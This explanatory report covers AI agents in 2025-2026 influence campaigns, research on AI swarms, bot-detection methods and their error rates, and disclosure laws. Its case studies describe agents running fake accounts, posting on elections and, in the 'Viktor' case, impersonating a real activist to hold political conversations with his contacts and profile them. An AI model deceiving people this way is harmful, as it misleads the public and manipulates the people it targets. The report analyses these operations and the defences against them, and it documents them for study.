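A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The GPT-3 account on Reddit needed other software to fetch a question, send it to the model and post the answer, always in that order. In an agent, the model chooses the steps:

1. A program gives the model a goal, a persona, notes on what it has done so far, and a list of tools, such as searching a platform or posting a reply.
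2. The model picks a tool and writes the input for it, for example the words to search for.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model picks its next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

Suppose an agent plays a gardener from Leeds and its goal is to join local discussions about transport. It searches for posts about a cancelled bus route and finds one by a woman it talked to last week. It has a note that her mother lives alone, so it asks how her mother will get to the shops. If the woman answers, it continues the conversation and adds to its notes, but if nobody does, it can try a different kind of post the next day.

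BlenderBot had no such notes, while an agent can save them in files and read them again months later. This also helps prevent contradictions, since an agent whose character has mentioned a dog can look this up before answering a question about pets. The model still has to search for the right note and identify it as relevant.

When a model plans an account's actions, the account's behaviour depends on what the model reads. The fox8 program, by contrast, seems to have picked each account's actions at random. In the 2025 influence-as-a-service operation, Claude was already choosing how each account should respond to a post.

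### The New York Times investigation

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents in influence campaigns. Investigators traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and the two Israeli ones to private companies. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The campaigns were still relatively crude, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026).

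The agents ran on open models, which anyone can download, change and run on private computers. The developers of these models can't watch for misuse or ban accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI can with their own customers. The public therefore has to rely on officials, platforms and the operators to learn what the agents did, and their versions of events differ.

Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the company IntelEye in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told The New York Times that it had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them over to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts about Israel's coming elections to boost engagement, and their posts both supported and opposed the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Sellek said the agents weren't very successful.

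He also denied that this was an influence campaign, describing it as "defensive research and testing" to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect such misuse. Posting on both sides is more consistent with a test than with a campaign for one candidate, but a company might also do it to show clients what its agents could do. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that Sellek admitted IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta said it had removed most of the accounts and called the operation a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts. Whatever the purpose, Israelis discussing an election received comments from software without agreeing to take part in a test. Critics had made the same objection to GPT-4chan and the Zurich experiment.

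The Iranian campaign reached more people, but the evidence that agents ran it is weaker. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a network whose targets, methods and audience match the newspaper's account. Meta removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as American activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. These personas ran meme accounts that posted against the Republican Party and about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also tagged real journalists and politicians.

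About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. The network's accounts averaged more than 2,500 followers each, compared with 74 for the fox8 bots. Meta estimated that the campaign had "moderate" reach, and a spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. The network also wrote directly to well-known politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, without success.

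Meta's findings on this network mention human "operators" and say that AI generated some of the content, but they don't mention agents. Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that it has not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale". This doesn't refute the newspaper's account, since US officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked, but the follower count is better established than the role agents played in attracting those followers. People also followed these accounts for memes, and posting memes demands much less of a persona than holding a conversation does.

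Officials said only that the Chinese campaign had experimented with the same basic approach.

### Operations that people still ran

In a Chinese campaign from the same year, people still did much of the work themselves. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes "Data Center Bandwagon", a group of ChatGPT users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments complaining that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted the comments with links to real news stories.

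The operators also invented personas of Chinese immigrants in the United States, including mothers, students and clerks, and used them to write to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The operators also asked it for code to handle logins and manage interactions on several platforms, apparently to automate more of the work.

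OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread much beyond the accounts that ran it. The company has a commercial interest in data centres, but it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. An account that complains about electricity prices is therefore much more likely to be run by a worried customer than by a Chinese contractor.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several operations that divided the work differently. In Kenya, one person supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts that were meant to look spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person also used this template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic concluded that the political posts had not reached any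 real people outside the network and the local influencers involved.

One person in rural Bangladesh automated more of the process. A program prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image descriptions, all in favour of the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in about 100 batches. Other software turned them into videos and scheduled them for publication. The operation could run for weeks with little attention, but its steps were fixed in advance, and nothing suggests that it adjusted them to viewers' reactions.

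In the Malaysian campaign, Claude mostly did programming. An operator with links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used it to build a commercial platform that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The platform combined census and voting data to choose messages for each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. Customers could also set how many artificial views a politician's posts should get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities.

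Operators can also give a chatbot a persona for their own use. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, Claude played a character called "Deadshot" on the operator's private platform. In hundreds of sessions, an instruction file gave it the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator used it to produce briefings and draft testimony for the United Nations, and also managed about 300 fake influencer accounts.

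### An agent that took over a real person's conversations

The operation that most resembled the gardener from Leeds impersonated a real person. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political wing. At least four of the people involved worked for the political wing's media outlets. They shared an agent called "Viktor", which ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files for each workspace. The files held banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, which the operators added to over time. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session.

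One operator had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style, and told it in Persian that it was now the activist. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. The network analysed 51,944 archived messages from such conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

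As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. In the small *Individual Turing Test*, acquaintances were better than strangers at picking out a volunteer's real replies, so fooling a man's own contacts would be harder than fooling strangers on Reddit. But Anthropic could see only the messages, and some contacts may have had doubts they didn't express. People also kept a good deal of control over the content, which a committee approved and proofreaders passed on to managers.

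| Operation | What the model did | What people did | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Wrote batches of 50 posts | Chose the topics and talking points | Confined to its own network |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Wrote comments and code, edited images | Prompted it for each task | Little engagement |
| Bangladesh | Wrote invented news in fixed batches | Set up the programs | Videos on several channels, reach unknown |
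| Malaysia | Built the platform, rewrote news | Chose targets, set the number of views | Only the operator's own figures |
| MEK | Held conversations, wrote posts, used stored instructions | Approved content, updated the instructions | Dozens of private contacts |
| IntelEye | Controlled about 1,000 accounts | Bought the accounts | Not very successful, by its own account |
| Iran | Ran accounts, according to US officials | Produced and spread content, according to Meta | About 79,400 followers |

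The table shows no steady rise in audience as people hand over more of the work. The comparison is rough, since the operations had different aims and the figures come from different companies.

### Comments for the algorithm and invented experts

Some automated accounts write mainly to influence what a platform shows other people. Meta describes a commercial operation in Israel that connected its accounts to an AI company's service, which wrote comments to suit each post. The comments made the operation's main accounts look popular, so that the platforms would show them to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Such comments have to be on topic but don't have to persuade anyone, and a fixed program can post them without an agent planning it.

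Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. They targeted audiences in eight countries, none of them Israel, so the operation seems to have been separate from IntelEye's. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. It is uncertain how many of these followers were real people, because the operation ran large clusters of fake accounts to inflate its popularity.

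A Russian network put more effort into its characters. It invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, with analysts and former officials who had AI-generated photos, biographies and research articles. The characters also spoke to the camera in videos, with the same faces as in their photos. Dialogue researchers had earlier struggled to keep facts about a character, such as its home town, consistent from one answer to the next. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some of them credited to the wrong authors.

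A detailed persona evidently doesn't attract an audience by itself. The network spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising, but Meta counted only about 200 followers for its Facebook pages and another 200 for its Instagram accounts. That is about $16 per follower, or more if some followers were fake.

Graphika's *Pundit by Prompt* describes recurring AI personas posing as commentators, whose operators may have been trying to make money rather than working for a government.

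### How common agents are

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* is the main evidence against a rapid spread of agents. The contractor found that posts by pro-Russia and pro-China fake accounts on X halved between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. It should have grown if agents had been opening many accounts. The contractor suggested that operators lacked the necessary skills or that X's defences were good enough to stop them.

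Operators reused old accounts. One account from 2024 still had a profile identifying it with the United States when its operator used it in a different campaign, sharing a video that attacked Armenia's prime minister during the Armenian elections.

A steady number of accounts is better evidence of who opens them than of who runs them, because an agent that takes over an old account doesn't change the total. IntelEye, for example, bought its accounts. The slower posting that Two Six Technologies observed could come from a person or a well-designed agent. Many pro-Russia accounts now stop posting for a long stretch each day, as if their owner were asleep, but software can follow the same schedule.

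The study also left out some of the accounts for which agents would be most useful. It covered only long-lived accounts on X that at least sometimes openly supported Russia or China or opposed Ukraine. These criteria would exclude the Iranian and Israeli networks, as well as any account that posted only about American electricity prices. The software's average precision was 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts it selected were probably mistakes.

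The study's audience data show a pattern like the one in OpenAI's Rybar case, where an established following mattered more than the text. A typical fake account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, an average of 15 pro-Russia accounts had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 reactions per post, though some reactions came from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% for all the fake accounts. Agents could help write more original posts, but they can't quickly build a following that large.

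### The argument about AI swarms

The strongest warnings about agents concern large groups of them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues set out the argument in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal Science in 2026. Filippo Menczer, who had helped to expose fox8, is one of the authors. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

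- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement and to people's responses
- need little human supervision
- can work across several platforms

People judge what others think partly by how many independent voices seem to agree. A swarm of AI-run accounts can create that appearance by giving each account its own age, job and way of writing. Readers may then mistake one operator's opinion for a consensus, even if no single reply is especially persuasive. The swarm can also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that get results.

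Together, the 2026 cases show most of these features, but no published case clearly combines them all. Viktor had a lasting memory and a stolen identity, but a committee supervised its work. IntelEye's agents ran with little supervision and achieved little. The Israeli commenting network coordinated over a thousand accounts, though its comments mainly promoted a few other accounts. The evidence is weakest for adaptation. Viktor answered people's messages, but that falls far short of a group of agents learning together which messages work.

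Accounts that share a model tend to return to the same ideas even when their personas differ, so varied voices may also be harder to produce than the argument assumes.

A simulation at the University of Southern California tested whether agents could coordinate without instructions from a person. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues put 50 agents on an artificial social network, where some ran an influence campaign and the rest played ordinary users. In one version the campaigners knew only their common goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they discussed strategy and voted on it. More closely organised campaigners shared each other's posts more, repeated similar messages and spread hashtags faster. Those who knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as those who discussed strategy and voted.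 The researchers later extended the simulation to 500 agents.

This makes self-organising campaigns more plausible, because they would need little direction from an operator. It doesn't show that they would influence people, since the audience also consisted of language models. Real platforms remove accounts, as X did with the Russian bot farm, and real users can ignore what they see.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a public site where AI agents were supposed to post and talk to each other while people watched. The security company Wiz found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 human owners, and that the site had no reliable way to check that an "agent" wasn't a person. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of how agents organise themselves. Its agents also weren't deceiving anyone by being software, because the site was openly meant for them.

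AI agents that can coordinate may still not change people's opinions. In October 2026, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, expressed doubts about their effect on opinion. Chat models did change people's minds in persuasion trials, but participants had agreed to those conversations, which lasted several minutes. The Iranian network's 79,400 followers don't show that it changed opinions, because people often follow meme accounts whose politics they already share.

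## Detecting and disclosing automated accounts, 2016 to 2026

Two Six Technologies only wanted to describe trends among fake accounts, so it could tolerate some mistakes by its software. A platform that suspends accounts has a harder problem, because some of its mistakes shut out real people. Lawmakers and platforms have therefore also tried having bots disclose that they are automated, and some people propose asking users to prove that they are human.

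### Four kinds of evidence

Detection programs look for signs of automation in four places:

- **Profile.** Many bots have new accounts, random-looking usernames and few followers, but follow a large number of accounts.
- **Text.** Scripted bots repeat themselves, use a small vocabulary and post links unrelated to what they write.
- **Timing.** Software can post at regular intervals all day and answer a long question within a minute, which is how Reddit users caught the GPT-3 account.
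- **Links between accounts.** Bots in a network often follow and repost each other, while few people outside the network follow them back.

The earliest detectors applied fixed rules to these signs, such as a limit on posts per day. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 system that used activity levels and reached up to 70% accuracy. Fixed rules need little computing power, but a posting limit can flag a football fan who posts heavily on match day and miss a bot whose operator keeps it below the limit.

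Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer in 2014 under the name BotOrNot and described it in a 2016 paper. For any public Twitter account, it computed more than 1,000 features covering all four kinds of evidence, including the emotional tone of the tweets, and passed them to a large set of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is less than a month old and, if so, whether most of its posts are retweets. Training on accounts already labelled as bot or human determines the questions in each tree, and the trees' combined results give the score.

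The score measures how much an account resembles the bots in the training data. A new kind of bot can therefore get a low score, as nearly all of the fox8 accounts did.

### How the text signal weakened

As dialogue models improved, bots gradually stopped producing the duplicate posts, vague replies and broken sentences that had revealed earlier bots as automated. A reader may look through a modern bot's posts and find nothing wrong with any of them.

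Software can still look for statistical traces of machine-generated text. GLTR, a program from 2019, checks how highly a language model ranks each word of a text among its predictions. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of alternatives the model might have written. Both rely on people choosing improbable words more often than models do, a pattern Holtzman and colleagues had measured. A 15-word tweet gives these programs little text to analyze, and a single unusual name can change the result.

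The computational Turing test showed that classifiers are better at detection when trained on replies from known models, but a platform seldom knows which model an operator is using.

### TRACE-Bot

TRACE-Bot, which a team led from Sichuan University published in April 2026, uses these text scores as one clue among several, drawing on three sources of information about an account.

The profile supplies the name, biography and location, along with numbers such as the follower count and the date the account opened. GPT-2 converts the written parts into a list of numbers.

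To check whether an account's behaviour follows a routine, a program records each post in order as one letter (O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply) and compresses the resulting string with zlib, a common file-compression tool. A string of 60 letters that repeats O, R, P shrinks to about 13 bytes, or 22% of its original size, while an irregular string might need 30 bytes or more. A string that compresses well therefore suggests a routine, but a bot that picks its actions at random, as the fox8 bots seem to have done, would not produce one.

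GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT score each tweet, and the program calculates the average, spread, maximum and minimum of each account's scores, along with the share that are high. A small neural network combines all the inputs and classifies the account as a bot or not.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. Fox8-23 pairs the 1,140 fox8 bots with 1,140 human accounts. BotSim-24 has 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 bots from a simulation in which language models ran the accounts. The team also removed each source of information in turn:

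| Information available to the detector | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behaviour and tweets | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile and behaviour | 98.03% | 98.45% |
| Behaviour and tweets | 92.76% | 78.25% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Behaviour only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| Tweets only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

The profile alone did as well as all three sources combined on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, although the paper attributes its results to the combination. Removing the tweet scores lowered the result by less than half a percentage point on one dataset and improved it on the other. The tweet scores were informative, since they were right about 80% of the time by themselves, but they added very little to the information in the profile.

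The profile's strength may partly come from how other researchers assembled Fox8-23. Its bots were active in 2022 and 2023, while its human accounts came from collections made between 2017 and 2019. TRACE-Bot's inputs include the date each account opened, and an account in a 2017 collection can't have opened in 2022. A classifier could therefore classify many accounts correctly by separating old accounts from new ones, which wouldn't help on a platform where people also open new accounts. Wang and colleagues did not test for this.

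### Why 98% accuracy misleads

Half of the accounts in Fox8-23 are bots, as are about two thirds of those in BotSim-24. The share on a real platform is much lower. If 1% of accounts are bots, a program that labels every account human is 99% accurate but detects no bots.

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are bots, and a detector that is right 98% of the time about both bots and people. It catches 9,800 bots and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000 people, or 19,800. That makes 29,600 flagged accounts, of which only about 33% are bots. The general formula is:

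share of flagged accounts that are bots = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of all accounts that are bots, c is the share of bots the detector catches, and f is the share of people it wrongly flags. With c at 98% and f at 2%, the result depends heavily on b:

| Bots among a million accounts | Accounts flagged | Bots among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 116,000 | 84% |
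| 1% | 29,600 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 20,960 | 5% |

Nobody knows what share of accounts on any large platform are bots. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots in 2017, but that estimate came from a detector closely related to Botometer and is affected by the detector's errors. The share of accounts that are bots posting text written by language models could be much smaller.

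TRACE-Bot's published percentages correspond to 4 wrongly flagged people out of 228 on Fox8-23 and 9 out of 200 on BotSim-24. If 1% of accounts were bots, about 36% of the flagged accounts would be bots at the first error rate and 18% at the second. For 90% of flagged accounts to be bots, a detector that still caught 98% of bots could wrongly flag only about one person in 900. A test on about 200 people is far too small to measure such a low rate.

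The share of bots caught is also a poor measure by itself. In the same tests, BotRuler, a competing rule-based detector, caught 99.9% of the bots in both datasets, but only because it labelled nearly every account a bot.

The labels may also be wrong. Researchers often label accounts by hand, and participants in the Mastodon experiment misidentified most accounts. The labels for the fox8 bots are more reliable because these bots posted ChatGPT's refusals. But their operators were careless to let those posts through, so a detector trained on them learns to recognize carelessly run bots from early 2023.

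Results from one set of bots may not apply to another. A detector that used only sequences of actions was right 82% of the time on Fox8-23 but 53% on BotSim-24, which is close to guessing. Both datasets predate the agent-run networks of 2026, and Wang and colleagues note that they tested only English-language Twitter data.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, found similar disagreement. Some studies reported accuracy above 98%, while another reported that up to 29.6% of bots using language models escaped detection. Operators can also manipulate detectors built on language models.

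### What X removed in 2026

Platforms have evidence that outside researchers lack, such as login records, email addresses and phone numbers. This should make the platforms' results better, but outsiders can rarely check them.

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts that had been replying to users automatically. Nikita Bier, its head of product, wrote that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). X also posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, as Montti (2026) reported in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

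Bier gave a total but no list of accounts or error rate, so nobody outside X can tell how many of the 42,000 belonged to people. The total also doesn't show how many bots remained. One user thanked Bier but guessed that there were "millions more", judging by the automated replies that kept arriving. Bier's wording also leaves out accounts where a person approves each reply before it goes out, as the researchers did on r/changemyview.

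On 27 August, X next announced that it had found a much larger network, a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Of these, 200 (0.1%) had posted about American data centres in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", as Nitzberg (2026) reported in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X hadn't said who ran the farm, what tied it to China, how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

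Darren Linvill, who had studied the reply bots on X in 2024, checked part of the claim using data that his centre at Clemson University keeps from suspended X accounts. X's screenshots showed an obscure hashtag about an electricity auction. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a search for the hashtag returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement and concluded that "no real humans" had seen them, while X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

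Linvill's search covered one hashtag, so it may have missed other posts by the 200 accounts, and it couldn't test the figure of 200,000. Zero engagement also doesn't prove that nobody saw a post, since most readers never like or answer what they read. But accounts that lasted for two or three posts had little time to find readers.

The findings don't establish that AI ran this network. Some of the posts included AI-generated cartoons, but most were links to news stories, which a simple script or a person could have posted. The network posted about the same subject as Data Center Bandwagon, the group that OpenAI banned from ChatGPT, but that isn't enough to show that they had the same operator.

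### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

California was the first American state to require some automated accounts to disclose that they are bots. Its bot law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, made it illegal to use a bot to deceive someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. A clear and conspicuous statement that the account is a bot is enough to comply.

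The law is narrow. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automatic, so it may not cover partly automated (cyborg) accounts. Anyone enforcing it must show that the operator meant to mislead people. A bot that argues about immigration without mentioning a candidate or ballot measure may be legal. The r/changemyview accounts probably would have been legal too, because they weren't selling anything or seeking votes. The law doesn't require platforms to find or label bots.

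Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act doesn't depend on the operator's motive. It has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer. Three of its duties matter for social bots:

- **Telling people that they are dealing with an AI.** The company or person that provides an AI system must design it so that people know this, unless it is obvious.
- **Marking what the system generates.** Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm.
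- **Labelling some published text.** Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say so, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. The Act makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg.

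The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines in July that list bots on social networks among their examples, according to the law firm William Fry. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, says the guidelines also cover AI agents but not simple rule-based replies. James M. Titus, a bot that gave such replies, would therefore have been exempt.

The European Commission also requires a genuine two-way exchange, in which the AI communicates directly with the person. The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram would seem to meet both conditions. The 686 reply bots on X may not, since they never answered anyone who wrote back. An operator who has ChatGPT write comments and posts them by hand would not meet both conditions, though the rule on published text might still apply.

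The Act applies to operators outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, shows that open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. Systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt, so a European version of the r/changemyview experiment might escape the duty if its researchers had built the system for that purpose.

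People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity are also exempt. According to Conventus Law, the Commission's draft guidelines interpreted this exemption narrowly, so it wouldn't cover someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The draft also said that platforms that only distribute AI-generated content don't count as users of the AI system. X therefore doesn't take on a bot operator's Article 50 duties just by showing the bot's posts.

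### Platform labels and who follows the rules

Mastodon lets account owners tick a box to mark their account as automated, and Twitter introduced a similar label in 2022 that also names the person or company behind the bot. Both labels depend on the owner's honesty, whereas Meta could label its AI characters reliably because it ran them itself.

The European rule on marking text has a related gap. Someone scrolling through replies will not know that a reply carries a machine-readable mark unless the platform checks for the mark and displays a notice.

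Disclosure rules bind honest operators first because such rules work on people who can be identified and have something to lose. A weather service has no reason to hide that its account is automated, and a company that sells a chatbot in Europe can be fined a share of its turnover. Someone running a romance scam in Cambodia is already breaking more serious laws and makes money by deceiving people. The authorities also have to find an operator before they can fine one, so enforcement still depends on detection.

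Partial compliance may even help deceptive accounts, because if most harmless bots carry a label, readers may start to assume that an account without one belongs to a person. The rules still have some use against companies that operate openly. IntelEye's co-founder, for example, gave an interview about its accounts, and a law with fines would have given such a company a clearer reason to label them.

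A label also doesn't stop a bot from persuading people, since GPT-4 did so in debates even when participants recognised it as an AI.

### Proof of personhood

An alternative to detecting automated accounts is to have people prove they are human. In a proof-of-personhood system, an issuer checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, and gives them a digital credential. When they open a social media account, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for that platform but different for every other. The platform can refuse a second account with the same code, but two platforms can't compare codes to link accounts belonging to the same person.

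Limiting each person to one account would make large networks much harder to build. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents had about 17,000 human owners, so this limit would have reduced the number of agents by almost 99%. The operator of a farm of 200,000 accounts would need 200,000 people willing to lend or sell their credentials.

The main drawback of these credentials is the risk to anonymity. The platform doesn't need to learn who someone is, but the issuer usually has to see a passport or collect biometric data. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises. Kenya suspended World's registrations in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in 2024. A well-designed system keeps the issuer from seeing where people use their credentials, but users have to trust that the design works and that no government will force the issuer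 to change it. If that trust is misplaced, someone who criticises the Iranian government from inside Iran could go to prison, which is a far greater harm than seeing a few more bots in the replies.

A strict limit of one account per person would also affect people with good reasons for a second one, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. People without identity documents might not get an account at all.

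Platforms could reduce these burdens by asking for proof only from accounts that a detector has flagged. In the example of a million accounts, 29,600 would have to respond. The 19,800 people among them would give up some privacy but could keep their accounts, so a false alarm would harm them less than a suspension would. False alarms would still do the most harm to people who post in unusual ways and can't safely identify themselves.

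Even a perfect credential shows only that an account belongs to a person, not who writes its posts. Someone with one verified account can still let a chat model answer every message.
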